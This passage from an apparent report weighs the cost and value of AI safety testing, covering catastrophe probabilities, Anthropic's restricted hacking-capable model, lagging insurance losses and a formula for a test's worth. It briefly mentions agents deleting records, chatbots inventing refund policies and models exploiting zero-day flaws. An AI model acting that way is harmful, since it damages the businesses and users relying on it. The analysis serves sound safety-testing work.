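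The cost is nearly as uncertain as the probability. Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. They compare this with the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction projects. If the total cost were $3 trillion, a yearly chance of about 1 in 3,400 would make the expected annual loss equal to the loss from the fraud.

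We can't tell from experience or expert opinion which row of the table is right. ChatGPT has been public for four years without a catastrophe on this scale. That record would have a 96 per cent chance if the yearly risk were 1 in 100, and a 99.96 per cent chance if it were 1 in 10,000. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) found researchers divided over how likely AI-enabled biological attacks or a loss of control were. It attributed the division partly to different expectations about what society would do to limit the risks. Some researchers might therefore consider a catastrophe unlikely because they expect developers to test for it, and their estimates wouldn't be a good reason to stop testing.

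Multiplying a disaster's potential losses by an invented probability can justify testing for anything, and can rank an imagined disaster above thefts that really happened. This is less of a problem when testers can check the steps that would lead to the disaster, such as whether a model helps novices do laboratory work or can break into well-defended computers. Testers would then have reason to raise the estimated probability if the model can do these things and to lower it if it can't.

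### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. According to Trout and colleagues, it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in every major operating system and browser without human help. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

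Here, evidence about what a model could do changed how Anthropic released it. But nobody can observe the loss that the restriction prevented, because records of losses would look the same whether Anthropic had prevented an attack or nobody would have attempted one. The loss might have been billions of dollars, if criminals would have used the model to attack hospitals and banks, or it might have been nothing.

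The benefit also depends on how soon other developers could match the model. If they were only months behind, the restriction could only delay the danger, though a delay is still valuable if defenders use it to repair their software. The organisations in Project Glasswing could help measure this benefit by publishing how many serious flaws they fixed before comparable models became widely available, and how many of those flaws attackers later tried to use. One drawback of the restriction was that defenders outside the programme had to wait for the same help.

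### Losses that arrive late

Allianz argues that losses usually lag behind the adoption of a technology and then grow quickly. It says that AI systems inevitably make errors, so even a small error rate produces many incidents once companies build the systems into everyday work. If so, the small number of confirmed claims today is weak evidence that there will be few in 2030.

Figures from Trout and colleagues make it plausible that insurance claims lag behind AI use. Business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If losses rise in line with spending and take a year to reach an insurer, the claims arriving at the end of that year reflect less than a quarter of the use at the time. The claims also involve older systems. Trout and colleagues write that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase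 in a year. And because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments, one fault could cause losses at thousands of customers at once, even if past records showed no loss of that kind.

They also say that the worst incidents appear to be getting worse, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. This is weaker evidence, because it compares a few chosen cases and leaves out earlier deaths, such as that of a pedestrian killed in 2018 by an Uber car with faulty software.

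The argument that losses may come later doesn't show which losses to expect. A forecaster could use it equally well to defend tests for slurs, deletions or biological weapons, and could extend the deadline each time the losses failed to appear. The argument is most convincing for failures that have already happened on a small scale and have a fast-growing number of chances to happen again, such as accidental deletion by agents. It is less convincing for offensive chatbot replies, since companies have had several years of heavy use in which to discover what losses they cause.

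### What one more test is worth

All four arguments concern how large a harm is or might become. A developer deciding what to test next needs to know something else, which is how much another test would reduce the harm. A simple estimate is

**value of a test = s × g × D − C**

where *s* is the chance that the test reveals a fault nobody knew about, *g* is the chance that somebody then fixes it, *D* is the resulting fall in expected loss, and *C* is the cost of the test. Some invented figures for the retailer's chatbot and the company's agent show how quickly the value can change:

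| Test | *s* | *g* | *D* | *C* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test for slurs, before there is a filter | 99% | 90% | $1,980,000 | $5,000 | $1,759,180 |
| Another test for slurs, with the filter working | 50% | 90% | $1,000 | $5,000 | −$4,550 |
| First attempt to make the agent delete records | 30% | 80% | $180,000 | $10,000 | $33,200 |
| Tenth attempt, after repairs | 2% | 80% | $180,000 | $10,000 | −$7,120 |

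The first test for slurs is worth more than anything else in the table, but a later one is not worth its cost. Defenders and critics of content testing could therefore both be right if the defenders mean the first test and the critics mean the hundredth. A company still needs cheap repeat tests whenever it changes the model, because an update can undo an earlier fix. The value in the third row also depends on how often deletions happen. If the expected loss from deletions were $10,000 a year instead of $200,000, even the first deletion test would cost more than it saved.

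Some of the largest losses score low on this formula. In the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, *D* was zero for any red team that attacked the finished model. In investment fraud, *D* is small if the scammer can switch to another model.

Measures other than testing AI models may save more money. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some with AI-generated impersonations of public figures. The Commission proposes that Meta verify advertisers, make scams easier to report and exchange warnings with banks. None of these measures requires another test of an AI model. Meta's first four annual risk reports had already identified the danger, yet it remained largely unchanged. The Commission also faults Meta for not studying the scammers' specific tactics, so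 a test that submitted fake advertisements to Meta's checks could be worthwhile. The findings are preliminary, and Meta can still contest them.

*g* was the weak point in Grok's case. The fault was public by May 2025, so another report would have been worth little unless it made the company act. Large fines could raise *g* for every developer that sells in Europe, and so make existing tests more valuable.

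For catastrophes, *D* is mostly guesswork, but developers can estimate the other terms. They can ask whether a test's result could still surprise them, and decide before running it which result would delay or restrict a release. If no result would, *g* is zero and the test offers no protection, however severe the harm.
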